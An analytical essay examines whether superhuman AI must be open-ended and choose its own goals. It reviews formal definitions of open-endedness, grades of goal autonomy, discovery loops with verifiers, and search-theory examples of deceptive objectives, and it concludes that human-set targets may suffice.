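# Whether superhuman AI requires open-ended agents that choose their own goals

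## The claim and the three statements inside it

In artificial intelligence research, open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples from outside computing. Some researchers hold that AI will need this capacity to outperform people at nearly everything. A few also hold that such a system would have to choose its own goals, because nobody can list in advance the intermediate results that lead to a breakthrough. Others expect that goals set by people, with training tasks that people choose or steer, can achieve the same result.

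The disagreement matters for safety. If only self-directed agents can become superhuman, then keeping an AI's goals in human hands limits its capability, and developers who give up that control will pull ahead of those who keep it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control and illustrates it with two imagined societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, researchers follow every interest and share whatever they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society looks too narrow to get far, while the free one may also discover better ways of killing people. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) says more bluntly that open-ended AI "trades control for creativity".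 Whether developers face that trade-off depends on whether the claim about self-chosen goals is true.

### Some terms

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, real or simulated, and observes what happens. A reward is a number that scores what happened. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error which actions raise its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones. Engineers normally write the rule that computes the reward, and the agent receives only the scores. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers often train such models further with reinforcement learning and use them as agents.

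A curriculum is the set of training tasks a learner gets and the order in which it gets them. People can write one by hand, draw tasks at random, or let another program choose them. Self-play is a machine-made curriculum in which the model supplies its own opponents or problems. For example, a Go program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of what to aim at and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply both parts. Colas and colleagues call agents that generate their own goals and learning signals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". The definition is useful because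 the two parts can be set separately. A machine might choose what to aim at while people still decide how to measure success.

### Three statements and who makes them

The claim that superhuman AI requires self-directed agents runs together three statements:

1. Superhuman AI must be open-ended.
2. Nobody can specify in advance the stepping stones to a breakthrough, that is, the intermediate results that bring it within reach.
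3. So the agent must choose its own goals.

"Superhuman AI" here means AI that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. A program that outperforms every human only at Go is superhuman in a narrow sense.

The main source for statement 1 is *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by eight researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper argues that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a superhuman intelligence must be capable of it too. This presumably assumes, though the paper leaves it mostly implicit, that a system unable to make discoveries would fall short of people at one of the things they do best.

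Much of what surrounds the word "must" in the paper is more tentative. Hughes and colleagues expect that scaling up models on passively collected data will soon stop producing gains and will not reach superhuman AI. They don't rule out a sufficient dataset, but they think it unlikely that anyone will collect one efficiently in advance. They sketch four overlapping routes to open-ended systems (reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms), without claiming that the list is complete or that researchers should follow it. Under reinforcement learning, they describe agents that set their own goals as "a nuanced extension". They also want people to guide the process towards knowledge that humans can understand and benefit from, but concede that nobody has solved how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without spoiling its open-endedness.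 A defender of statement 3 would emphasize that concession, though Hughes and colleagues treat the problem as work to do and not as proof that guidance must fail.

Statement 2 goes back to the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that great achievements come more from serendipitous discovery than from pursuing a measured objective. A forum review of the book gives the example of vacuum tubes, which turned out to be a step towards the computer, although someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have begun with them.

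Clune (2019) built a research programme on the same idea in *AI-GAs*, short for "AI-generating algorithms". He contrasts these with what he calls the manual path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then face the huge job of fitting them together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, and would generate the environments in which agents train. Clune describes two ways to generate these environments: a "target-task" approach, which has a particular final task in mind, and an open-ended one, which endlessly generates new challenges along with solutions to them. He thinks the target-task approach may work when the learner is already close to the desired skill, but expects it to fail for something as ambitious as general AI.

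Clune judges it more likely that the AI-generating path will produce general AI first, though he says he is highly uncertain and thinks either path could get there first. In the conclusion he says that ranking the paths was not his main purpose. He uses "general AI" to mean AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, which is a lower target than the superhuman AI in the claim. He also separates general AI from open-endedness. One could give an AI-generating algorithm the target of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and it would stop once it succeeded. His best evidence is that evolution produced human minds without aiming at them, which shows that an open-ended process can produce general intelligence but leaves open whether any other kind of process can.

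So neither Clune nor Hughes and colleagues assert statement 3. The closest claim in the older literature is a view that Colas and colleagues attribute to developmental approaches to AI, which are inspired by how children learn. On this view, only autotelic agents, which set their own goals, can explore open-ended environments and build up repertoires of skills. But this claim is about the range of skills an agent learns, and a child can learn a wide range of skills without being superhuman.

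*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) presents a much stronger version, in which a fixed set of values cannot sustain open-endedness, so a system's goals must themselves be open to revision. But the paper defines open-ended intelligence as something that keeps transforming its own purposes, so statement 3 follows from the definition. The claim then depends entirely on statement 1, which needs a reason why superhuman AI must be open-ended in that sense.

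This kind of shift in meaning is easy to make. Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues, which contains nothing about who sets the goal, but they describe open-ended AI as adapting "without being given an explicit goal".

### The gap

Statement 3 does not follow from statements 1 and 2, even if both are true. If nobody can list the stepping stones before the work begins, it may still be possible to choose each one as it appears. A research director can use this year's results to decide what to try next without having foreseen any of them, and so can a program that pursues a target set by people.

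AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, shows that a system can be open-ended without choosing its own goal. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. Nobody listed those strategies in advance, but the goal of winning at Go was fixed. Go is a single game with clear rules, so this example does not settle what happens in science or engineering.

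Ecoffet and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the same point with their two societies. Both societies want the same technology, but they differ in who picks the steps and who shares what. The free society gets its advantage without giving up the common aim.

Statement 3 requires a further premise, roughly that nobody who keeps a human target can choose the steps toward it well enough. There are several ways to spell out this premise, some better than others.

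The simplest argument is that people cannot review choices as fast as machines make them. That may well be right, but it only rules out having people make the choices. A machine could choose just as fast while pursuing a goal that people set.

A more serious candidate is bias. Whoever has a target in mind will favour steps that look like progress towards it, but the steps that matter may not look like progress (search theorists call such a target deceptive). How strong the bias is depends on how the chooser uses the target. A health ministry that wants better medicines can still pay for basic biology that has no foreseeable use in a drug.

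The third possibility is that people cannot tell which results are worth keeping. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call a version of this the verifier gap. The value of a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, may become clear only after long use, and by then the concept may have changed the standards people judge it by. I think this is a real difficulty, but it applies to whoever does the choosing. A self-directed agent can't foresee a concept's value any better than a human committee can, unless it is a better judge. Cao and Yang suggest keeping apparently useless ideas alive long enough to find out, much as human science does by letting many people follow their curiosity. A patient human funder could do that too.

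### Four grades of goal autonomy

Much of the evidence concerns systems that fall between an agent that follows orders and one that chooses all its own goals, so it helps to grade systems by how much of the goal-setting people leave to the machine.

| Grade | What people set | What the machine sets | The same with a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target and every step | Nothing | The teacher hands out every exercise |
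| 2 | The target | The steps towards it | The teacher announces the exam, and the student decides what to practise |
| 3 | A standard of what is interesting | The goals that meet it | The teacher says "do something interesting in chemistry" |
| 4 | Nothing | The goals and the standard | The teacher says nothing, and the student decides what is worth doing at all |

Self-set goals, in the sense statement 3 requires, appear only at grade 3 and above. At grade 2 the machine may pick thousands of subgoals, but each is a step towards something that people asked for. The border between grades 2 and 3 is blurry in practice. For example, "cure Alzheimer's disease" is a target, but "advance medicine" could be either a target or a standard of interest.

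AlphaGo is at grade 2 because people fixed what counts as winning and self-play supplied the opponents. Clune's open-ended approach is only at grade 3, because researchers would still write the reward for the program that generates environments. The reward Clune finds most promising favors environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for agents from earlier environments, and in which those agents learn faster than they would from scratch. This is still a human standard of what is interesting, though a very abstract one. Only the self-revising purposes in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* require grade 4.

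The grades apply to the whole system. In Clune's scheme, another program sets the tasks for the agent in training, so the agent alone would be grade 1. Colas and colleagues note that engineers can often turn a system with externally set goals into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent. Read literally, then, statement 3 can depend on which software one counts as part of the agent, which is a weakness in a claim about superhuman AI.

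Most published scales of autonomy measure something other than who chooses the goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, so the user sets the goal at every level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise treats autonomy and the complexity of an agent's goals as separate properties. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the grades. It distinguishes weak autonomy, choosing actions under goals that come from outside, from strong autonomy, setting one's own goals and values. Grades 1 and 2 are weak in this sense and grade 4 is strong. Grade 3, where the machine sets its own goals but not its values, fits neither category.

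Setting goals also differs from having final authority over them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of a goal, wherever the goal came from. By this test, an agent is autonomous if its owner writes its goals and then gives up the power to revoke them, but not if it thinks up its own projects under a working human veto. So even if statement 3 were true, people could let an agent choose its goals without immediately giving up control, though a veto is of little use if nobody understands what it is for.

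### What would count for and against the claim

Statement 3 is a claim about necessity, so one clear case of a generally superhuman system built at grade 1 or 2 would refute it. Statement 1 could still be true, because such a system might be open-ended, as AlphaGo was. A generally superhuman system at grade 3 would refute only the stronger view that the machine must also set the standard.

Evidence for the claim would be a lasting ceiling that lifts only when an AI sets its own goals. It is hard to show that nothing else would lift it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, but a larger network and a larger pool of tasks both widened the range of what it could do, so that ceiling had ordinary causes. A convincing test would hold the model, the data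 and the computing power fixed and change only who sets the goals.

There is also some dispute about how to measure superhuman AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-level generality as a reference point and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including ones outside the human domain. On that measure, beating people at a long list of known tasks would not be enough. A counterexample would have to meet a higher standard, but a system would have no greater need to set its own goals to meet it.

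Nobody can run the decisive comparison yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that fully autonomous agents are not in operation, although taxonomies include them. Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels by whether they can invent their own concepts and revise their own standards of success, and they also find no clear example for the top level. They place the AlphaEvolve family, which improves programs against a fixed automatic check, on the second-lowest level. Because this placement depends on who supplied the concepts and checks rather than on how good the results are, a system on a low level may outdo every human at its task.

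The evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind can support a different sort of conclusion. A formal definition determines what follows from calling a system open-ended, but it can't establish what engineers can build. Search theory can prove that aiming at a target fails on some problems, but it leaves open how common those problems are. History includes discoveries of the relevant scale, but nobody can rerun it with different goals. Experiments can change the goals and compare the results, though mostly in small worlds or on problems whose answers a program can check. Record-setting systems show what is sufficient in their own domains. Tests of problem choice provide evidence about whether machines could take over choosing problems and do it well. Forecasts record what people close to the work expect.

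## What the formal definition of open-endedness does and does not prove

Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended depends on what "open-ended" means. Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one whose results stay both new and learnable, and they state these two conditions precisely enough to check.

### The two conditions

A system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, which may be research papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go program. An observer $O$ who has seen the first $t$ artifacts uses a statistical model to predict a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far off that prediction is, so a large loss means a big surprise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever is random.

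The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

If the observer stops learning at any time $t$, for every artifact after $t$ there is a later one that the observer would predict even worse.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

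This means the observer can predict any artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if it meets both conditions.

The simplest loss that works is $\ell(t,T)=T-t$, the number of steps the observer has to look ahead:

| Artifacts seen | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
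| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An observer who has seen two artifacts has a loss of $\ell(2,5)=3$ on the fifth and $\ell(2,6)=4$ on the sixth. However many artifacts the observer has seen, the loss keeps rising for later ones, so the system is novel. After the observer sees two more artifacts, the loss on the fifth falls to $\ell(4,5)=1$. The system is learnable because the loss on any future artifact falls in this way as the observer sees more of the artifacts before it.

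As a concrete example, Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading each paper would help the student predict later ones.

### What passes and what fails

The definition requires both novelty and learnability, and two imaginary televisions illustrate why. The first shows only static. An observer gradually learns what static looks like, but later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static isn't novel. On the second, someone keeps switching to a random channel. Each switch can surprise the observer, but having watched the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

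A less welcome example also meets the definition, at least for an observer who scores predictions by squared error. It is a running tally of fair coin tosses that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. The best prediction of any future tally is the current one, and the average squared error of that prediction is the number of tosses in between, $T-t$, which gives the losses in the table.

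Hughes and colleagues would presumably answer that the tally interests nobody. In their scheme, the observer's choice of loss decides what is interesting, and the main restriction is that the observer must choose it without knowing the system. That is reasonable, but it means that the judgement of what is worth learning comes from outside the definition. The coin also has no goal and no competence at anything, so being open-ended is clearly not enough to be intelligent. The claim about superhuman AI works only as a claim that intelligence of that kind requires open-endedness.

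The novelty condition is also weak, because artifacts must keep getting harder but the increases may shrink towards zero. Learnability requires the average loss to fall with every additional artifact, which is so strict that one confusing paper could violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows the loss to rise with a probability below some small $\delta$.

Meeting the formal definition also does not mean that a system has explored its subject thoroughly. An open-ended system can produce surprises for years and still miss something easy. For example, other researchers have beaten reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

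### Who is watching, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them without surprise. The system is open-ended only for an engineering student, who finds the designs new and can learn from them.

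In Go, an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find AlphaZero novel. An average player would find it novel at first, but after a while could no longer work out how to use its strange moves, so it would stop being learnable for them. An expert, who knows more than the average player but less than the oracle, would find it both novel and learnable.

This makes open-endedness relative to an observer, though not arbitrary. Once researchers fix the observer, they can measure how well it predicts the system. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree if their predictions approach those of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weights every computable explanation, with more weight on simpler ones. No real observer can carry out that method in full, so in practice whether a system counts as open-ended still depends on the observer.

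The conditions apply to an endless sequence, but any real observer stops at some horizon $\tau$. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to $\tau$, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every $\tau$. AdA was finitely open-ended, because its novelty levelled off after about a month.

Even an ordinary reading list can be open-ended for a limited time. Suppose the articles in the current Wikipedia are arranged in order of difficulty. Now and then the reader meets an article more surprising than any before it, and earlier articles help with later ones because their topics are connected. The list counts as open-ended until the reader's memory fills up. Learnability then fails because the reader forgets material that later articles depend on, such as what a derivative is when trying to learn the chain rule. If the list covered a narrower field, such as elliptic-curve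 cryptography, the reader would understand every article much sooner, and novelty would run out before learnability failed.

The list is a hand-made curriculum. People wrote the articles and chose their order, and the "system" only presents the next page. Hughes and colleagues observe that such a list eventually ends, whereas people go on to make new discoveries even in narrow fields, by experiment and reasoning. A defender of self-chosen goals can cite this, but it only shows that the list needs extending. It does not settle whether the extensions must come from a machine with its own goals or could come from researchers who add new problems as old ones are solved.

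### AlphaGo and language models under the definition

The paper's first worked example of an open-ended AI system is AlphaGo, whose goal people had fixed. The artifacts here are the successive policies, or rules for choosing moves, that training produced. AlphaGo won with some moves that human professionals would have considered improbable. People who studied its play improved their results against it, but training then produced new policies that beat them too.

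Go is a narrow domain, and Hughes and colleagues concede that its rules keep the search manageable and that this kind of self-play can't by itself produce science that combines insights from distant fields. This is a good reason to want richer environments and broader tasks, but not yet a reason to want agents that set their own goals, since someone else could give them a broad goal.

*ROTATE* (2025) later applied the definition in the same way, using both conditions unchanged to classify a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The method's designers chose to drive the training with regret, the gap between how well an agent does and how well it could have done.

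In the AlphaGo case, open-endedness was a property of the sequence of policies rather than of any single policy. If the engineers had stopped training and kept the last policy, they would have had a superhuman Go player that no longer produced new policies. At least in a narrow domain, then, a system can stay superhuman after the process that made it has stopped being open-ended. A general system would be different if its work included making discoveries year after year, but even then the open-endedness might belong more to a laboratory, with its models, archives and staff, than to any single agent.

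Hughes and colleagues use language models and similar systems as their example of AI that is not open-ended. Developers typically trained the models of the time on a fixed dataset. Since the model learned the patterns in that dataset, a capable enough observer could learn them too. After that, individual outputs would still vary, but the observer would know the distribution they came from, so the outputs would stop being novel.

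The paper uses different observers for AlphaGo and for language models. AlphaGo counts as open-ended for a human expert, while language models are not open-ended for "any observer who can model their training dataset", which no human can do. If the observer were a human with limited memory in both cases, a language model could also look open-ended for a long time, as the paper acknowledges. A nearly omniscient observer would rule out AlphaGo too, because it would already know everything AlphaGo could find. To restore the contrast, Hughes and colleagues point to narrower tasks, such as planning, where models failed to produce new and correct solutions. That evidence describes models from 2023 and 2024.

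Sheth and colleagues also mention two ways the argument does not fit real models. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions, so the data are not really fixed. A model's output also depends on the text it has been given, which could in principle let it recombine ideas endlessly if something outside the model checked the results. They therefore describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have a lasting memory and agents that modify themselves somewhere along it.

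### The argument for necessity

The case that superhuman AI must be open-ended goes roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People, individually and as societies, gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended discovery.
3. So superhuman AI must be capable of open-ended discovery.
4. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep producing novelty.
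5. Discovery is a process of experience, in which each attempt depends on what the earlier ones showed. So superhuman AI will have to gather evidence as it goes.

In a 1969 paper, before open-endedness had a formal definition, A. V. Reader argued that the range of tasks people can master has no limit, so a machine could keep impersonating a person only if it were open-ended too. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) quotes Reader's paper.

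The move from human discovery to machine discovery is plausible if the "wide range of tasks" includes research, but it supports open-endedness only over a long, finite period. No human makes discoveries forever. A system that produced more and better science than any person does in a fifty-year career would have outdone every individual, even if it then stopped making discoveries. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard: a superintelligence should be more capable than large organisations of people. Organisations outlive careers and build on each other's work, so this standard implies a much longer horizon, but still a finite one. The finite limit matters because a curriculum curated by people can also meet the definition up to a horizon, and nobody has shown that the horizon must be too short.

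The claim that discovery is a process of experience is partly right. Hughes and colleagues point out that people seldom record neatly and completely how ideas develop, so a model has few examples of the process to imitate. Cao and Yang similarly observe that the mathematics texts in training data use the concept of an eigenvalue but almost never show somebody struggling without it and then inventing it.

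The paper's more formal reason is weaker. Hughes and colleagues hold that a system must continually adapt to the artifacts so far and to the observer's changing beliefs to keep producing novelty and learnability. But their own examples don't need to adapt to the observer. The Wikipedia list doesn't respond to its reader, and AlphaGo didn't adjust its training to what the experts watching it had learned. The definition requires only that the observer be able to follow. Science probably does require adapting to evidence about the world, but that follows from what science is like, not from the conditions of novelty and learnability.

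### Can a fixed dataset support endless discovery?

The fixed-dataset step is the most technical part of the argument, and it is correct about pure imitation. If a system only reproduces the patterns in its data, an observer who already knows those patterns can learn nothing more from it.

But a fixed starting point can have unlimited consequences. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and mathematicians still haven't run out of theorems to prove. AlphaGo found new strategies in training while the rules of Go stayed the same. In both cases the new results come from computation and checking, and an observer with limited computing power can't predict them from the starting point alone. So a system that only samples will run out of novelty, but one that also searches and tests its results may continue much longer.

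*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind. A model generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, the accepted ones go into a store, and the developers retrain the model on the store. Systems that write mathematical proofs and check them with a program work this way. Whether the loop keeps finding new valid results depends a good deal on how the developers retrain the model.

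Suppose that each retraining favours results already in the store. Take a stored result $x$ and a valid result $y$ that the model hasn't found yet, and let $o_t$ be the odds between them in round $t$, meaning how many times likelier the model is to generate $x$ than $y$. In the simplest case every round multiplies the odds by the same factor,

$$o_{t+1}=e^{\eta}\,o_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the reward for stored results. With $\eta=1$, ten rounds multiply the odds in favour of $x$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model locks in on its early successes, and Avestimehr and colleagues prove that it may then never find some valid results that it could have reached at the start.

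The remedy is to pull each new version of the model back towards a fixed base, such as the original pretrained model. If $\lambda$ is the strength of that pull, the total shift in the log odds settles at $\eta/\lambda$ instead of growing forever. If $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the odds never move by more than a factor of $e$, about 2.7, so the model keeps trying things it hasn't yet found.

A model with a fixed base can go on discovering, but each new discovery takes more attempts. If the probability of hitting a result falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha>1$ from the easiest results to the hardest, then finding $D$ different results takes a number of attempts proportional to $D^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts. If checking is imperfect, then as real discoveries become rare, even a small rate of false acceptances can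 add mistakes to the store faster than new knowledge.

The pull towards the base also can't give the model any chance of producing something that neither it nor the base could produce before. The system needs another source of variety to do that, such as mutation, recombination, broader exploration or human guidance. Cao and Yang connect this limit to their worry that AI systems recombine concepts but don't invent them. It is unclear how much the limit restricts language models, because they usually give every possible text some tiny probability. The practical obstacle may be the computation needed to produce such a text more than strict impossibility. The mathematics also describes probabilities over results, not how neural networks learn.

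Avestimehr and colleagues identify four failures: forgetting, too little exploration, a verifier that rejects good results, and a store contaminated with bad ones. They do not list a lack of self-set goals. They describe human guidance as helpful, since people can steer the model towards neglected areas, contribute their own results and improve the checking.

Developers have been moving away from purely fixed datasets. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data AI systems generate through interaction, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly. This fits the view that superhuman AI needs experience, but it considerably weakens the argument that today's approach can't supply it.

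### When people can no longer follow

The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended looks false if it is taken literally, with people as the observers. Suppose an AI designs drugs that work, but on principles that no person can grasp, so studying the first hundred drugs doesn't help anyone predict the next. The AI is better than every human at drug design, but it is not learnable for human observers and therefore does not meet the definition of open-endedness.

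One reply is that the observer could be a second AI or the system itself. The definition allows both, and either may still be able to learn from the drugs. AlphaGo can count as its own observer, since it played against its own new strategies during self-play and learned from them. This reply preserves the necessity claim, but only as the claim that the system must keep producing artifacts that surprise and teach some observer. The paper's conclusion sets a stricter requirement, that the artifacts be novel and learnable "for a human observer".

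Hughes and colleagues also reply that nobody should want the incomprehensible system. They treat people's ability to understand the results as a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building, because people can't oversee a process whose results they don't understand. That seems right for safety. But then "must" means that developers ought to build superhuman AI this way, not that superhuman AI is impossible otherwise.

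### Definitions that mention goals and rewards

The formal definition most likely to support self-set goals would be one built for agents with goals. Sigaud and colleagues propose such a definition, starting from a simpler idea than novelty plus learnability. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which the process produces something new to that observer. They then apply this idea to goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an extra input and learn to reach it. Such an agent faces an open-ended problem if its goals come from an open-ended process.

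Sigaud and colleagues deliberately leave open where an agent's goals come from. An agent is extrinsic if its goals come from outside, autotelic if it generates all of them itself, and teachable if other agents or people can influence the goals it generates. All three kinds can be open-ended. An agent that generates its own goals may still not be open-ended, because it may keep picking from the same small set. Sigaud and colleagues add that open-endedness is harder to achieve in a purely autonomous agent, which must find every new goal without help, than in a teachable one.

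Sigaud and colleagues point out that their definition admits some trivial cases. An agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 qualifies if the observer is naive enough. So does an agent that aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum. Hughes and colleagues can exclude the counter, because an observer who has learned the rule predicts every number perfectly, but their definition still admits the coin tally. More seriously, Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't imply that the agent gets better at anything.

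Their paper also contains a better argument for self-set goals than anything in the definitions. They criticise an earlier framework in which every task comes with its own reward, noting that designers can't write rewards in advance for tasks they can't anticipate. An open-ended agent would therefore have to supply its own rewards unless people could write a general test that covers unanticipated tasks, which is sometimes possible. For example, a proof checker can judge a proof of a theorem that nobody had thought of when its programmers wrote it. The argument still holds where no such test exists, which is where the verifier gap described by Cao and Yang begins.

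Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, take up the missing link to performance. They object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without learning anything that helps it do better. Their own definition asks how much an agent must know to earn a given reward. They work with bandits, simple problems named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward of action $A$, the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is

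$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge \rho} I(\theta;A).$$

$I(\theta;A)$ is the information that the choice of action carries about the environment, so $B_\rho$ is the least information an agent needs to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising $B_\rho$ at a steady rate. An environment of eight slot machines is not open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify the best machine, and after that nothing useful is left to learn.

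Zhu and Van Roy's "insatiable linear bandit" is an environment that meets the definition. It works like an infinite row of switches with hidden values, which are negative on average, though about one in six is positive. In each round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise. It can always earn more by finding more switches with positive values. An agent that only considers the first hundred switches stops improving. A standard method that considers all the switches at once turns on too many with negative values, and its expected reward falls without limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it starts by considering a few switches and adds more on a suitable schedule.

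The agent pursues one reward throughout, which its designers set, and in this construction they also supply the widening schedule. The result disproves any general claim that an agent with a fixed goal must run out of things to learn. It doesn't show that fixed goals work in science, because Zhu and Van Roy have so far defined open-endedness only for bandits. In a bandit, no action changes which actions are possible later, so an agent never has to go through an unpromising intermediate result to reach a good one.

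## When aiming at a distant goal fails: arguments from search theory

Outside bandit problems, a program often has to pass through unpromising results to reach a good one, and search theory studies how it can do so. The field provides the best theoretical argument for giving up a target, which is that pursuing some targets directly leads a search further away from them.

### Sparse and deceptive objectives

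An objective is the score that a search tries to raise. A sparse objective stays the same almost everywhere, so the search has nothing to follow. Clune borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. The bacteria and their descendants would all score zero until one had roughly the mind of a child, so until then the breeder would have no reason to prefer one over another.

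An objective is deceptive if it distinguishes between candidates but favours the wrong ones. The search then settles on a local optimum, a solution that is better than any nearby one but far worse than the best. Clune considers deception a worse problem than sparseness, and he expects any score for general intelligence that people could write down to be both sparse and deceptive.

A row of six positions is enough to show deception at work:

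| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

A hill climber starts at position 1 and moves to a neighbouring position only if the score is higher there. After two moves it stops at position 3, which scores 2, because both neighbours score 1. A novelty seeker ignores the score and moves to any neighbouring position it hasn't visited, so it reaches position 6 in five moves. A walker that steps left or right at random also gets there, but needs 25 moves on average. The novelty seeker can't recognise position 6 as the best, so someone has to record the scores along the way and pick out the highest afterwards.

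The hill climber gets trapped because it never accepts a lower score, not because it has a target. If someone who knows the terrain sends it to position 5 first and lets it follow the score from there, it will move on to position 6, which scores 10, rather than back to position 4, which scores 1. The subgoal does have to be well placed. If the climber is sent to position 4 instead, it will go straight back to position 3, because its only other neighbour, position 5, scores 0.

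The climber can also escape without help from anyone who knows the terrain. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search from "novelty-augmented optimization", which adds a novelty score to the objective. Suppose the climber gets a bonus of 3 points for any position it hasn't visited. At position 3, staying scores 2 and moving to position 4 scores 1 + 3 = 4, so it moves. At position 4, going back scores 2 and going on to position 5 scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it goes on. The next move takes it to position 6. Any bonus above 2 works here, and the target never changes. This is grade 2 autonomy, in which people set the target and the machine finds the steps.

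### A hundred yes-or-no choices

The row suits a novelty seeker because only one direction ever leads somewhere new. Suppose instead that a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include each of 100 components in a machine, and that only one combination works. There are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A program that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Every untested combination is as new as any other, so a pure novelty seeker has no reason to favor the right one.

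A helpful score makes the same problem easy. If the score counts how many choices are correct, a climber can flip one choice at a time, keep the flips that raise the score, and finish after at most 100 tests. But if the score is zero until all 100 choices are right, the climber has no more guidance than the novelty seeker. Whether to follow a target therefore depends on how well the score guides the search toward it, and there is no general rule for how well it does.

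Supporters of novelty search can fairly reply that it compares behaviours rather than raw designs. Countless controllers make a walking robot fall over immediately, and novelty search counts them all as one behaviour. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) points out that comparing behaviours often makes the search manageable, especially if it starts with simple designs and adds complexity gradually.

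But then someone has to decide what counts as a behaviour. Suppose that, in the 100-choice problem, we describe each design by its number of yeses. Then there are only 101 behaviours. If the right answer is yes to everything, the novelty seeker will find it quickly, because it favours counts it hasn't produced before. If the right answer has fifty yeses, it shares its description with about $10^{29}$ other designs, and once the novelty seeker has found any one of these, the rest no longer count as new.

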